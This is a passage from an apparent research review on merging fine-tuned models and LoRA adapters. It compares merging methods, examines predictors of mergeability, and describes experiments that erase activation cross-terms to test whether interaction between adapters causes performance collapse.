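| TSV-M | 98.2% | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Averaging | 95.9% | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| DARE | 95.6% | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Task arithmetic | 91.0% | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| TIES | 84.2% | 0.46 | 0.54 |

These predictions are useful because the score was fitted without data from the held-out task, but they account for only about 20% of the variation where the correlation is 0.45 and about half where it is 0.70. A small neural network given the same measures did slightly worse than the weighted sum on ViT-B/16.

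Five measures kept the same sign for all five methods and both models. The right-hand column shows how each did by itself on ViT-B/16.

| Measure | Average weight × 1,000 | Correlation with accuracy when used alone |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between the loss gradients for the model's weights | −23.5 | −0.26 to −0.06 |
| Overlap of the updates' main input directions | +8.2 | −0.07 to +0.06 |
| Distance between the weight updates | −8.1 | −0.21 to −0.07 |
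| Cosine of the loss gradients for the weights | +2.0 | −0.03 to +0.09 |
| Cosine of the loss gradients for the input image | +1.0 | −0.04 to −0.02 |

Gradient distance was the most consistent predictor. Removing all six gradient measures lowered the average correlation by 0.15 on ViT-B/16 and 0.13 on ViT-B/32, more than removing any other group of measures. Removing the effective-rank measures slightly improved the predictions.

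By itself, overlap of input directions had almost no relation to accuracy. It has a positive weight only in the score that also accounts for the other measures, many of which are related to overlap. That weight seems to contradict the theories in which overlap is harmful, but it is weak evidence that overlap helps, because adding or removing a measure can change its sign.

### What gradient distance measures

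Zhou and colleagues connect their result to *Model Merging by Uncertainty-Based Gradient Matching* (2023), which traces the error of weighted averaging to a mismatch between gradients. The 2023 paper, however, compares the gradient of one task's loss at the weights of that task's expert with its gradient at the weights that joint training on all the tasks would reach. Zhou and colleagues compare the gradients of two experts, using ten images per task.

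They read a small gradient distance as a sign that the two models are compatible. It could just as well be a sign that both gradients are small. For gradients g₁ and g₂,

‖g₁ − g₂‖² = ‖g₁‖² + ‖g₂‖² − 2(g₁·g₂)

If the gradients are at right angles, the last term is zero and the distance depends only on their sizes. Two gradients of size 1 are then 1.4 apart, while gradients of size 1 and 10 are 10.05 apart. A model with a gradient of size 10 would be far from every partner, whatever the partner's task.

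The cosine, which measures agreement in direction and ignores size, received less than a tenth of the weight given to distance and was nearly useless on its own. This suggests that distance, which seems to describe the pair, may mostly describe the two models separately. If so, the best predictor in the study is compatible with the view that mergeability is intrinsic.

Zhou and colleagues also tried to apply the finding by fine-tuning the ViT-B/16 models again with a penalty on large gradients and merging all 190 pairs. Mean normalised accuracy rose by 0.39 to 0.72 points for four methods and fell by 0.11 for TIES. The gains are small, and normalised accuracy also rises if a penalty makes the experts weaker. The penalty also encourages smaller updates, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of gradient distance.

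### Why a pair's average cannot settle the dispute

The outcome in this study is the average normalised accuracy of the two tasks, which doesn't show which task lost accuracy. For example, *When Are Nearby Experts Composable?* (2026) compared six methods on language models. All six had a positive average gain over 525 evaluations, but with one of them the worse-off task lost 0.33 points on average.

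Averaging also makes partners seem to matter when they don't. Suppose that how well a task merges depends only on the task itself, so that task A always keeps 90% of its expert's accuracy, task B 95%, task C 80% and task D 60%.

| Pair | Task A keeps | Partner keeps | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 90% | 95% | 92.5% |
| A and C | 90% | 80% | 85% |
| A and D | 90% | 60% | 75% |

The average varies by 17.5 points with the choice of partner, although no partner affects A. A score that measured how sturdy each partner is would rank these pairs perfectly. Correlations of 0.45 to 0.70 on held-out tasks could therefore occur even if Rahamim and colleagues were right.

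### Methods or coefficients

The argument that mergeability depends on the merging method rests on how the measures' weights differ between methods. On ViT-B/16, Zhou and colleagues compared the five measures with the largest weights for each method and found that pairs of methods shared 64% of them on average. Averaging, DARE and TSV-M had the same top five. Task arithmetic and TIES shared a different top five, with only two measures in common with the first group.

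This grouping is hard to explain by how the methods work. For a pair of models, averaging and task arithmetic use the same formula, with coefficients of 0.5 and 0.3 respectively, yet they had only two of five measures in common. Averaging had all five in common with DARE, which deletes 90% of the values at random.

The coefficients offer a simpler explanation. Zhou and colleagues multiplied the combined update by 0.3 for task arithmetic and TIES, the two methods with the lowest accuracy, but not for the other three. The results for these two methods probably depend partly on how well each task tolerates a weakened update, which is dilution rather than interference. Repeating the analysis with a tuned coefficient for each method would show whether the methods still fall into two groups.

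Other experiments show more directly that the method matters. *DivMerge* (2025) compares several methods on all 21 pairs of seven classification tasks and on pairs of text-generation tasks. On classification, mean normalised accuracy ranged from 88.5% with averaging to 99.2% with a method that learns a coefficient for every layer and task. The ranking of methods also depended on the kind of task. Multi-SLERP scored 3 points higher than averaging on classification but 18 points lower on generation, where its results also varied widely between pairs.

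*SimMerge* (2026) uses the similarity between models to choose a merging method for each combination, and its choices outperformed the methods it was compared with. Every method fell further below the task's expert as the number of merged models rose from two to four.

Aharon and colleagues kept both the adapters and the partners fixed. Adding their four sound adapters at full strength lowered the GSM8K score by about 10 points. Halving the coefficients avoided this loss, and so did TIES, which scored 71.2%. GSM8K tests a skill that the base model already had, so these results don't contradict Cao and colleagues' claim about newly trained tasks. But they show that damage under one merging method may not occur under another.

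### How much the choice of partners matters

*Change Partners at Every Layer* (2026) compares the effects of partners and merging methods in one experiment. It divides a set of CLIP image tasks into groups and merges each group. Partners are chosen at random or for similarity, and either stay the same throughout the network or change at every weight matrix. The table gives mean accuracy in percent. ACE is another merging method.

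| Method | Fixed partners, random | Fixed partners, similar | Changing partners, random | Changing partners, similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 57.4 | 57.7 | 61.9 | 60.4 |
| TSV-M | 73.8 | 71.2 | 78.4 | 75.3 |
| Iso-CTS | 77.6 | 73.1 | 69.7 | 73.7 |
| ACE | 77.8 | 75.4 | 80.8 | 78.5 |

Choosing similar partners instead of random ones changed the mean by 0.3 to 4.5 points, while changing the merging method changed it by up to 20. Similar partners did worse than random ones in six of the eight comparisons, so the advice to merge similar models, which follows from Zhou and colleagues' results for pairs, does not hold for these groups.

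Pulici and colleagues used TIES to merge 200 pairs of their Wikipedia LoRA adapters, and sorted the pairs into four equal groups by how different the two articles were. The mean change in accuracy was between −1.6 and +0.1 points in every group, with no trend across the groups. The distance between the adapters' weights did not predict the change either. Pairs from the same subject area lost more accuracy than pairs from different areas (2.6 points versus 0.5).

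These results make it doubtful that similarity is a good guide to choosing partners. They are weaker evidence on whether the choice matters at all, because averages over many tasks can hide one very harmful pairing, and Pulici and colleagues' merges did so little damage that there was not much to predict.

### How far the settings explain the disagreement

The studies differ enough that all three claims could be partly right:

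| Study | Models | Partners in each merge | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahamim and colleagues, facts | LoRA adapters on one matrix | 50 | Whether one answer is right |
| Rahamim and colleagues, tasks | LoRA adapters on many layers | 10 | Accuracy on one task |
| Cao and colleagues | GLUE models and LoRA adapters | 7, or 1 in the pair tests | Relative loss on each task |
| Zhou and colleagues | Fully fine-tuned image models | 1 | Average for two tasks |

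With 50 partners, differences between individual partners largely average out, so the remaining variation in outcomes depends mostly on the adapter. The choice of partner can matter more when there is only one. The adapter's effect could simply reflect how close the base model already was to the right answer.

The damage also differs in severity. With TSV-M, the pairs of image models lost less than 2% of their experts' accuracy on average, so Zhou and colleagues were mostly explaining small differences between successful merges. The properties that produce those differences may do little to explain a loss of 70%. Cao and colleagues report collapse in some of their 28 pairs of language models, but the losses they publish for single tasks all come from merges of eight models.

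The choice of merging method may also matter more with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. *Rethinking Layer-wise Model Merging through Chain of Merges* reports its largest gains with LoRA. On fully fine-tuned ViT-L/14 models, the simpler Iso-C reached 98.2% of the experts' accuracy, slightly more than Chain of Merges at 97.6%.

Different settings can't explain every disagreement, however. Cao and colleagues claim that incompatible tasks fail whatever the merging method, while Zhou and colleagues claim that a pair can merge well under one method and badly under another. These claims contradict each other, at least if both are meant to be general. An intrinsic score can't fully explain the outcome either, because the ordering by score didn't hold in small merges.

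### A crossed experiment

Settling the dispute means merging every adapter with every partner under every method and recording the result separately for each task. *Predicting Mergeability of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Updates* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a suitable outcome, the gain that adapter i retains when merged with adapter j. It is measured separately for each adapter in a pair, since i can lose all of its gain while j loses none. The paper also proposes predicting retention from the first tenth of training, but its published numbers come from a simulator and pilot runs, so they are not evidence about real merges.

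Four invented results show what the crossed design could reveal:

| | With partner C | With partner D |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter A keeps | 20% | 80% |
| Adapter B keeps | 70% | 90% |

Adapter B withstands merging better than A, and C is a more harmful partner than D. But replacing D with C lowers A's score by 60 points and B's by only 20. If C were equally harmful to every adapter, both scores would fall by the same amount, so the extra 40 points A loses are specific to its combination with C.

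If Cao and colleagues are right, such gaps should be large and remain under every merging method. If Zhou and colleagues are right, they should be large but change with the method. If Rahamim and colleagues are right, they should be small, and A should do about as badly with D as with C.

The experiment would need several precautions:

- **Several adapters for each task.** Training them from different random seeds would separate a fragile task from one unlucky adapter.
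- **Adapters of every kind.** The set should include adapters that have collapsed before and adapters that survive only some merges, as well as robust ones.
- **A tuned coefficient for every method.** Each adapter should also run alone at that coefficient, to measure dilution.
- **Larger groups as well as pairs.** A collapse that needs seven partners would not show up with one.
- **A continuous outcome.** Accuracy can't rise above 100%, so a robust adapter may seem unaffected by a harmful partner. The probability the model gives to the right answer would show smaller changes.

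The statistical analysis also needs to account for the dependence between pairs that share an adapter. Pulici and colleagues did this by shuffling the adapters' labels many times and checking how often the shuffled data gave a result as strong as the real one. The same method would work here.

Testing 20 adapters with five methods would take 950 merges for the pairs alone. Zhou and colleagues have already made that many for each of their two CLIP models, and they needed both tasks' accuracies to compute their averages. Analysing each task's accuracy separately would answer the question for pairs of fully fine-tuned image models without new training, but someone would still have to run the merges for LoRA adapters.

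## Whether interaction between adapters causes the collapse

If a crossed experiment showed that adapter A loses its skill when merged with adapter B but not with other partners, it would identify the harmful partner but not how it does harm. The two adapters' shifts to the model's hidden states might simply add up, with B's shift large enough to make task A fail. Alternatively, the adapters might interact, so that together they cause a change that neither causes alone. Smaller updates or coefficients should fix an excessive shift, whereas an interaction would require a method that targets it directly.

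Zhu tested whether interaction causes the collapse in 2026 by removing it from merged models that had collapsed. Most of the damage remained, which is good evidence that interaction was not the main cause in those merges. But the merges used much larger coefficients than people normally choose, so collapses under plain averaging may have a different cause.

### Measuring the interaction

The activation cross-term is the part of the merged model's hidden state that the two adapters' separate shifts leave unexplained. Zhu computes it from four runs of the same prompt, with neither adapter, A alone, B alone and both:

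I = h(AB) − h(A) − h(B) + h(0)

In the toy network below, each of three layers multiplies its input by one weight. Every weight is 1 in the base model. Adapter A adds 0.5 to each weight, adapter B adds 0.2, and the input is 2.

| Model | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A alone | 3 | 4.5 | 6.75 |
| B alone | 2.4 | 2.88 | 3.46 |
| Both | 3.4 | 5.78 | 9.83 |
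| Base plus the two separate shifts | 3.4 | 5.38 | 8.21 |
| Cross-term | 0 | 0.40 | 1.62 |

The shifts add exactly in the first layer, and a cross-term appears from the second layer on.

Now suppose that task B fails whenever the final output exceeds 5. The merged model outputs 9.83 and would still output 8.21 without the cross-term, so adapter A's own shift is enough to make the task fail. If the limit were 9 instead, the interaction would cause the failure, because the output exceeds 9 only with the cross-term. Nobody knows where such limits lie in a real network, so the size of the cross-term isn't enough to tell whether the interaction causes the collapse. Testing that requires removing the cross-term and checking whether the task recovers.

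Zhu and colleagues measure interaction in the model's output with the *interaction ratio* R. They first predict the merged model's next-word probabilities on the assumption that the adapters don't interact. For each word, the prediction is proportional to

p(A) × p(B) ÷ p(0)

where p(A), p(B) and p(0) are the probabilities from the two experts and the base model. Rescaling makes the predictions add up to 1. The ratio is then

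R = D(merged, predicted) ÷ D(merged, base)

D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical sets of probabilities and grows as they become more different. Zhu and colleagues average the numerator and denominator separately over prompts and coefficients before dividing.

For example, suppose the next word can only be "yes" or "no". The base model gives "yes" a probability of 50%, and each expert gives it 80%. The prediction is about 94%. R is zero if the merged model matches this prediction, but about 46% if the merged model gives 80%, even though it then agrees exactly with both experts.

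A high R therefore does not necessarily indicate harm. On code prompts, R averaged 2.5% for merges of a code and a maths adapter and 8.5% for merges of a code and a safety adapter. It was highest, at 9.3%, for two code adapters that differed only in their random seed, which are unlikely to ruin each other's performance. Zhu and colleagues point out that merging two such adapters nearly doubles the movement in one direction, so the network's curvature has a larger effect.

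### Erasing the cross-term

Zhu trained rank-16 LoRA adapters for Qwen2.5-1.5B on six tasks, with three random seeds per task: maths, code, instruction following, safety, summarisation and translation. Zhu rescaled every update to the same norm so that no adapter could dominate just because its update was larger. Zhu also ran reduced versions of the experiments on Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-7B.

Zhu erases the cross-term by subtracting it from the merged model's hidden state between two layers, then runs the later layers as usual. In the toy network, erasing 0.40 after the second layer leaves 5.38. The third layer multiplies this by 1.7 to give 9.15, which is 0.94 more than the base output plus the separate shifts. More than half of the final cross-term returns because the third layer still contains both adapters' changes.

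A language model has many more layers in which the cross-term can regrow, with 28 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. When Zhu erased the cross-term at layer 3 or 8, at least 99% of its size had returned by the end of the network, and it pointed in nearly the same direction as before. The share that returned was 94% after erasure at layer 14 and 84% at layer 20.

In merges of a code and a safety adapter, erasing the cross-term at layer 25 reduced R by 56%, while erasing it at layer 3 or 8 barely reduced R. Changes of the same size in other directions raised R on average, so the reduction came from removing the cross-term specifically.

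However, these merges combined only two adapters and had lost almost no accuracy, so there was no collapse to repair. Erasure changed the most likely next word for at most 6% of the prompts.

### Erasure in a collapsed merge

To study a collapse, Zhu used the merge of all six adapters at a coefficient of 1.5, which had cut the code score from about 0.9 to 0.40, 0.19 and 0.67 in the three runs. With six adapters, the cross-term is the merged hidden state minus the base state and the six adapters' separate shifts. Near the output, it was about twice as large as the merged hidden state.

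Erasing the cross-term at layer 25 left the code score unchanged in all three runs. Erasing it at layer 14 or 20 lowered the score on average. At layer 8, erasing it recovered about a third of the loss in two runs but lowered the score in the other. Zhu had left layer 8 out of the planned test because he expected the cross-term to regrow.

The unchanged score at layer 25 is weaker evidence than it looks, because Zhu erased the cross-term only once, at the last token of the prompt, with three layers remaining. A new cross-term then forms at every token the model generates. Zhu therefore repeated the test, erasing the cross-term at every position in the prompt and the answer, at up to three late layers. The code score rose in one run and fell in the other two, ending between 0.25 and 0.39, compared with 0.89 to 0.92 for the experts.

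This is much better evidence. With the cross-term held at zero in those layers, the separate shifts were still enough to break the model.

One result counts against the stronger claim that the interaction plays no part in the damage. When Zhu removed only a quarter of the cross-term at every position, the code score rose in all three runs, by 0.24, 0.10 and 0.01. The average gain was about a quarter of the drop that merging had caused. However, the same treatment made the experts' own answers less probable, and Zhu has no explanation for it.

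The result was similar on Qwen2.5-7B. Zhu merged three adapters (maths, code and safety) at a coefficient of 2 and erased the cross-term once, at the last token of the prompt. This recovered at most 4% of the lost performance. The collapse was milder, though, and only one of the three runs met the criterion Zhu had set in advance, an average loss of at least 25% on code across four merging methods. That run lost 30.2%, and the other two lost 24.7% and 23.2%.

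Zhu also argues that the separate shifts must cause the damage because changing the coefficient changes the damage. With six adapters on the small model, lowering the coefficient from 1.5 to 1 reduced the average loss from 0.49 to 0.12. But the coefficient also changes the interaction, so this result alone can't distinguish the two causes, and the argument depends on the erasure results. In the toy network, the cross-term after layer 2 is proportional to the product of the two adapters' changes, so lowering both coefficients from 1.5 to 1 reduces the cross-term to 44% of its size and the weight changes to 67% of theirs.

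A more direct test would generate answers from the predicted probabilities that define R, which contain no interaction. Erasing the cross-term from a hidden state only approximates this, because the remaining layers can produce new interactions.

The tests were also small. The small model's maths test had eight problems, so each was worth 12.5 points. Three runs can show whether a result repeats but can't measure its size precisely. If an intervention had no real effect, all three runs would still move in the predicted direction by chance one time in eight.

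The main reason for caution is that these merges moved the model unusually far. Six orthogonal updates of equal size, each multiplied by 1.5, add up to a change 3.7 times as large as a single update, whereas averaging eight unscaled ones gives a change only 0.35 times as large. The GLUE and LoRA merges in which Cao and colleagues found collapses under averaging probably moved the model less than the individual experts did, unless one update was much larger than the rest. An excessive overall shift is therefore a plausible explanation for Zhu's collapses but a poor one for those under averaging. Dilution, or a modest shift in a direction to which the task is sensitive, would better explain the latter. Nobody has repeated the erasure test on averaged adapters.

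### Comparing merging methods

If the amount of interaction determined the damage, a merging method that produced less interaction should perform better. Zhu compared four methods on the six-adapter merges at a coefficient of 1.5. The table gives averages over the three runs. "Trimming" means using only the first step of TIES. The second-to-last column gives the distance between the merged model's hidden states and the experts' (representation bias), and the last gives how far the merged model's hidden states are from additive, relative to the total shift.

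| Method | R | Code score | Distance from experts | Non-additivity of hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIES | 0.93 | 0.84 | 26.7 | 2.00 |
| Trimming | 0.77 | 0.73 | 31.2 | 2.22 |
| Task arithmetic | 0.64 | 0.42 | 38.1 | 2.33 |
| DARE | 0.68 | 0.18 | 44.7 | 2.37 |

Both hidden-state measures ranked the methods correctly, while R was highest for the best method. Much of this reversal came from the way R handles TIES. Each method's prediction used its own version of the separate updates, and TIES shrinks an update when combining it with others. When Zhu used the same prediction for all four methods, R was no longer useful for identifying the best one, because its values differed by no more than 0.015 although the methods' code scores differed by 0.6 or more.

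R did better on Qwen2.5-7B, ranking the methods correctly in seven of nine combinations of run and coefficient. But it failed in the only combination that met the collapse criterion, where the hidden-state measures again ranked all four methods correctly on both GSM8K and HumanEval. A random ranking of four methods would be correct one time in 24, so the agreement across both models matters more than any single ranking.

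The hidden-state measures rank methods well, but that doesn't show what causes the collapse either. Distance from the experts is nearly a measure of the damage itself. The last column measures the same kind of non-additivity that Zhu removed without repairing the collapse, so a quantity can rank methods correctly without causing the damage.

The size of the merged update may explain the whole ranking. TIES produces a much smaller update than task arithmetic because it averages the values that agree in sign instead of adding all the values. Trimming also shrinks the update, though less. DARE multiplies an update's norm by √10, or about 3.2, because it keeps one value in ten at ten times its size, although Zhu describes it as preserving the norm. When the coefficient is already too high, the methods with smaller updates should do best and DARE should do worst, which matches the results. Retuning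 the coefficient for each method would show whether anything else separates them.

### How the prompt changes the result

R also depends on how the experimenter words the prompt. Zhu and colleagues compared merges of code and safety adapters with merges of code and maths adapters, using the same 60 public code prompts in three formats:

| Format | R for code and safety minus R for code and maths |
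|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 6.9 points |
| Instruction template used to train the adapters | 0.3 points |
| Chat template not used in training | 12.5 points |

They had predicted that the chat template would also remove the difference. It did not, which suggests that familiarity with the training format matters, rather than templates in general.

The training template hardly reduced the interaction itself, but it made both adapters change the output far more than they did on plain prompts, and R divides by that change. For the code and safety adapters, the divergence between the merged model and the base model rose about thirteenfold, from 0.025 on plain prompts to 0.32 with the template. An interaction of 0.002 would therefore give an R of 8% on plain prompts and 0.6% with the template.

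This effect disappears when the merge contains more adapters. The table gives Zhu's results for the training template at a coefficient of 1:

| Adapters merged | R | Average drop in score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.003 | 0.056 |
| 4 | 0.198 | 0.032 |
| 6 | 0.821 | 0.120 |

When the number of merged adapters increased from two to six, R rose about 250-fold but the damage only doubled. Raising the coefficient of the six-adapter merge to 1.5 then quadrupled the damage, while R fell from 0.82 to 0.64. The same template can therefore make interaction look negligible in a small merge and overwhelming in a larger one, and neither result is a good guide to how much performance is lost.

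Zhu and colleagues conclude that evaluations in the training format can miss interference, and recommend testing merged models on plain prompts as well. Testing the formats that users will send is sensible, but the warning assumes that a higher R on plain prompts means worse answers. Their later results give little reason to think so, because when they ran the code that the merged models wrote, the results were too imprecise to show whether pairs with a higher R also lost more performance.

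Interaction also varied with the subject of the prompt. On maths prompts, the gap between the two pairs was only 0.1 points, possibly because R measures only the first word of the answer. Over whole answers, the gap was 1.9 points.

### When hidden states simply add up

The cross-term should be small if averaging weights also averages hidden states, the property that Zhou and colleagues named *cross-task linearity* in 2024. Writing f(θ) for the hidden state at some layer of a model with weights θ, they express it as

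f(αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) ≈ αf(θ₁) + (1 − α)f(θ₂)

If this held exactly for every model along the way, the cross-term would be zero. The merged weights θ₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂ lie halfway between θ₀ + 2Δ₁ and θ₀ + 2Δ₂, so

f(θ₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂) = ½f(θ₀ + 2Δ₁) + ½f(θ₀ + 2Δ₂)

Each expert also lies halfway between the base model and the model with that expert's update doubled, so f(θ₀ + 2Δ₁) = 2f(θ₀ + Δ₁) − f(θ₀), and the same holds for Δ₂. Substituting both gives h(AB) = h(A) + h(B) − h(0).

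Zhou and colleagues also prove an approximate limit on the error:

error ≤ ½ × α(1 − α) × curvature × ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

The curvature is the maximum rate at which the slope of the network's output changes with its weights. The formula omits terms that matter only when the weights move far. Doubling the distance between two models quadruples the limit, so the network should be close to linear for small updates and quickly become less so as the coefficients rise.

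Zhu's measurements fit this. In merges of two adapters, the cosine similarity between the actual and predicted hidden states was 0.93 to 0.98. In the collapsed six-adapter merge, the cross-term was larger than the state, so linearity had broken down. With only a test of linearity, one could easily have concluded that this breakdown caused the collapse. Only the erasure experiment shows that the separate shifts were enough to cause it on their own.

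Results on training length give another reason to treat linearity and merging damage as separate. Zhou and colleagues found that the length of fine-tuning had little effect on linearity in ResNet-18, an image model, while more pretraining clearly improved it. Horoi and colleagues, however, found that longer fine-tuning makes LoRA merges much worse. The comparison is loose because the models and methods differ, but these results are hard to explain if non-additive hidden states are the main source of harm.

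### Whether the skill is destroyed or displaced

A merged model that fails a task may still contain most of what the task needs. Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Task Information for Improved Model Merging and Compression*, tested this by randomly dividing the weights of a CLIP image model into eight equal parts and fine-tuning a different part for each of eight tasks. No weight changed for more than one task, so the updates could not cancel, and the merged model contained each one in full, scaled by the common coefficient.

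| Training | Experts' accuracy | Merged accuracy | Normalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.8 | 71.5 | 77.0% |
| Separate weights for each task | 89.8 | 68.8 | 76.6% |

Merging did the same damage either way, which is some of the best evidence against the first explanation, that opposing changes to the same weights cause the damage. The result doesn't show whether an excessive shift or an interaction is responsible, because updates to separate weights can produce both. The common coefficient also scaled down each update, so part of the damage may not come from interference.

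For ordinary fine-tuned models, Wang and colleagues recover each task with a *mask*, which keeps some values of the merged update and sets the others to zero. It keeps a value when

|own update| ≥ λ × |merged update − own update|

where λ is tuned for each task and the merged update is the plain sum. With λ = 1, this picks whichever is closer to the task's own update, the merged value or zero. If a task's own change to a weight is 0.5 and the others add 0.2, the merged value is 0.7. Keeping it leaves an error of 0.2, and deleting it would leave an error of 0.5. If the task's own change is 0.1 and the others add 0.6, the merged value is again 0.7, but deleting it is much better.

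The masks recovered nearly everything. These are average accuracies for fully fine-tuned models, with a separate mask for each task:

| Model | Tasks | Experts | Task arithmetic | With masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 8 | 92.8 | 70.8 | 92.6 |
| ViT-B/32 | 20 | 91.3 | 60.6 | 90.6 |
| ViT-L/14 | 20 | 94.7 | 74.0 | 93.7 |
| T5-large | 7 | 85.9 | 71.9 | 86.8 |
| T5-large | 11 | 78.7 | 63.6 | 76.5 |

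Wang and colleagues conclude that merging preserves the information for each task and that interference prevents the model from using it. This conclusion is somewhat too strong, because they build each mask from the expert's own update, which reintroduces information about the expert. With λ = 1, every value the mask keeps has the same sign as in the expert's update.

The objection is stronger for LoRA. A mask needs one bit per weight, or 16.8 million bits for a matrix with 4,096 inputs and outputs. A rank-8 adapter for that matrix has 65,536 numbers, which take about 1 million bits at 16 bits each. The mask is therefore 16 times as large as the adapter, and could in principle encode the adapter without using the merged weights.

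Other recoveries have the same problem. In *Learning to Recover Task Experts from a Multi-Task Merged Model*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) regain more than 95% of the experts' performance by adding low-rank corrections to the merged weights, but they train these corrections to reproduce the experts' weights. Huang and colleagues restored single tasks with patches that also came from the experts' own updates, and these patches damaged the other tasks.

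A fairer test would use nothing from the expert, and Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) come close to one in *MOMA*. They ran labelled examples through merged classifiers and assigned each new input to the class whose examples had the most similar representations on average. With as few as five examples per class on language tasks, this did much better than the merged model's own output layer. The classes were evidently still separate inside the model, but their positions no longer matched the output layer.

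Kong and colleagues then looked for the simplest correction that would realign the representations with the output layer. A rotation, which leaves the distances between representations unchanged, restored most of the accuracy, and more flexible corrections added little. They had to fit the rotation to the expert's representations, but a rotation can't separate classes that merging has mixed together.

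This supports displacement, at least in classifiers, but the comparison doesn't include the base model. The base model's representations may also separate the classes well enough for the nearest-examples test. If they do, the success could come from pretraining even if the adapters' contribution is gone.

A correction at the end of the network does not always work either. *SyMerge* reports that a better-trained output layer raised the accuracy of a task-arithmetic merge by 10.5 points. But in a harder case, where ordinary merging collapsed, the task-specific corrections of Yang and colleagues reached only 25.6%. The paper attributes this to damage deeper in the network. If so, the skill could not be recovered from the final representation, even if earlier layers still held some of it.

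Nobody has run such a test on the language adapters that collapsed in Cao and colleagues' merges. It would only require training a small classifier separately on the hidden states of the base model, the merged model and the expert, using the same labelled examples. If the classifier were no more accurate with the merged model's hidden states than with the base model's, merging would have removed what the adapter added. If it were nearly as accurate as with the expert's, the skill would still be there, and a better prompt or output layer might bring it back.
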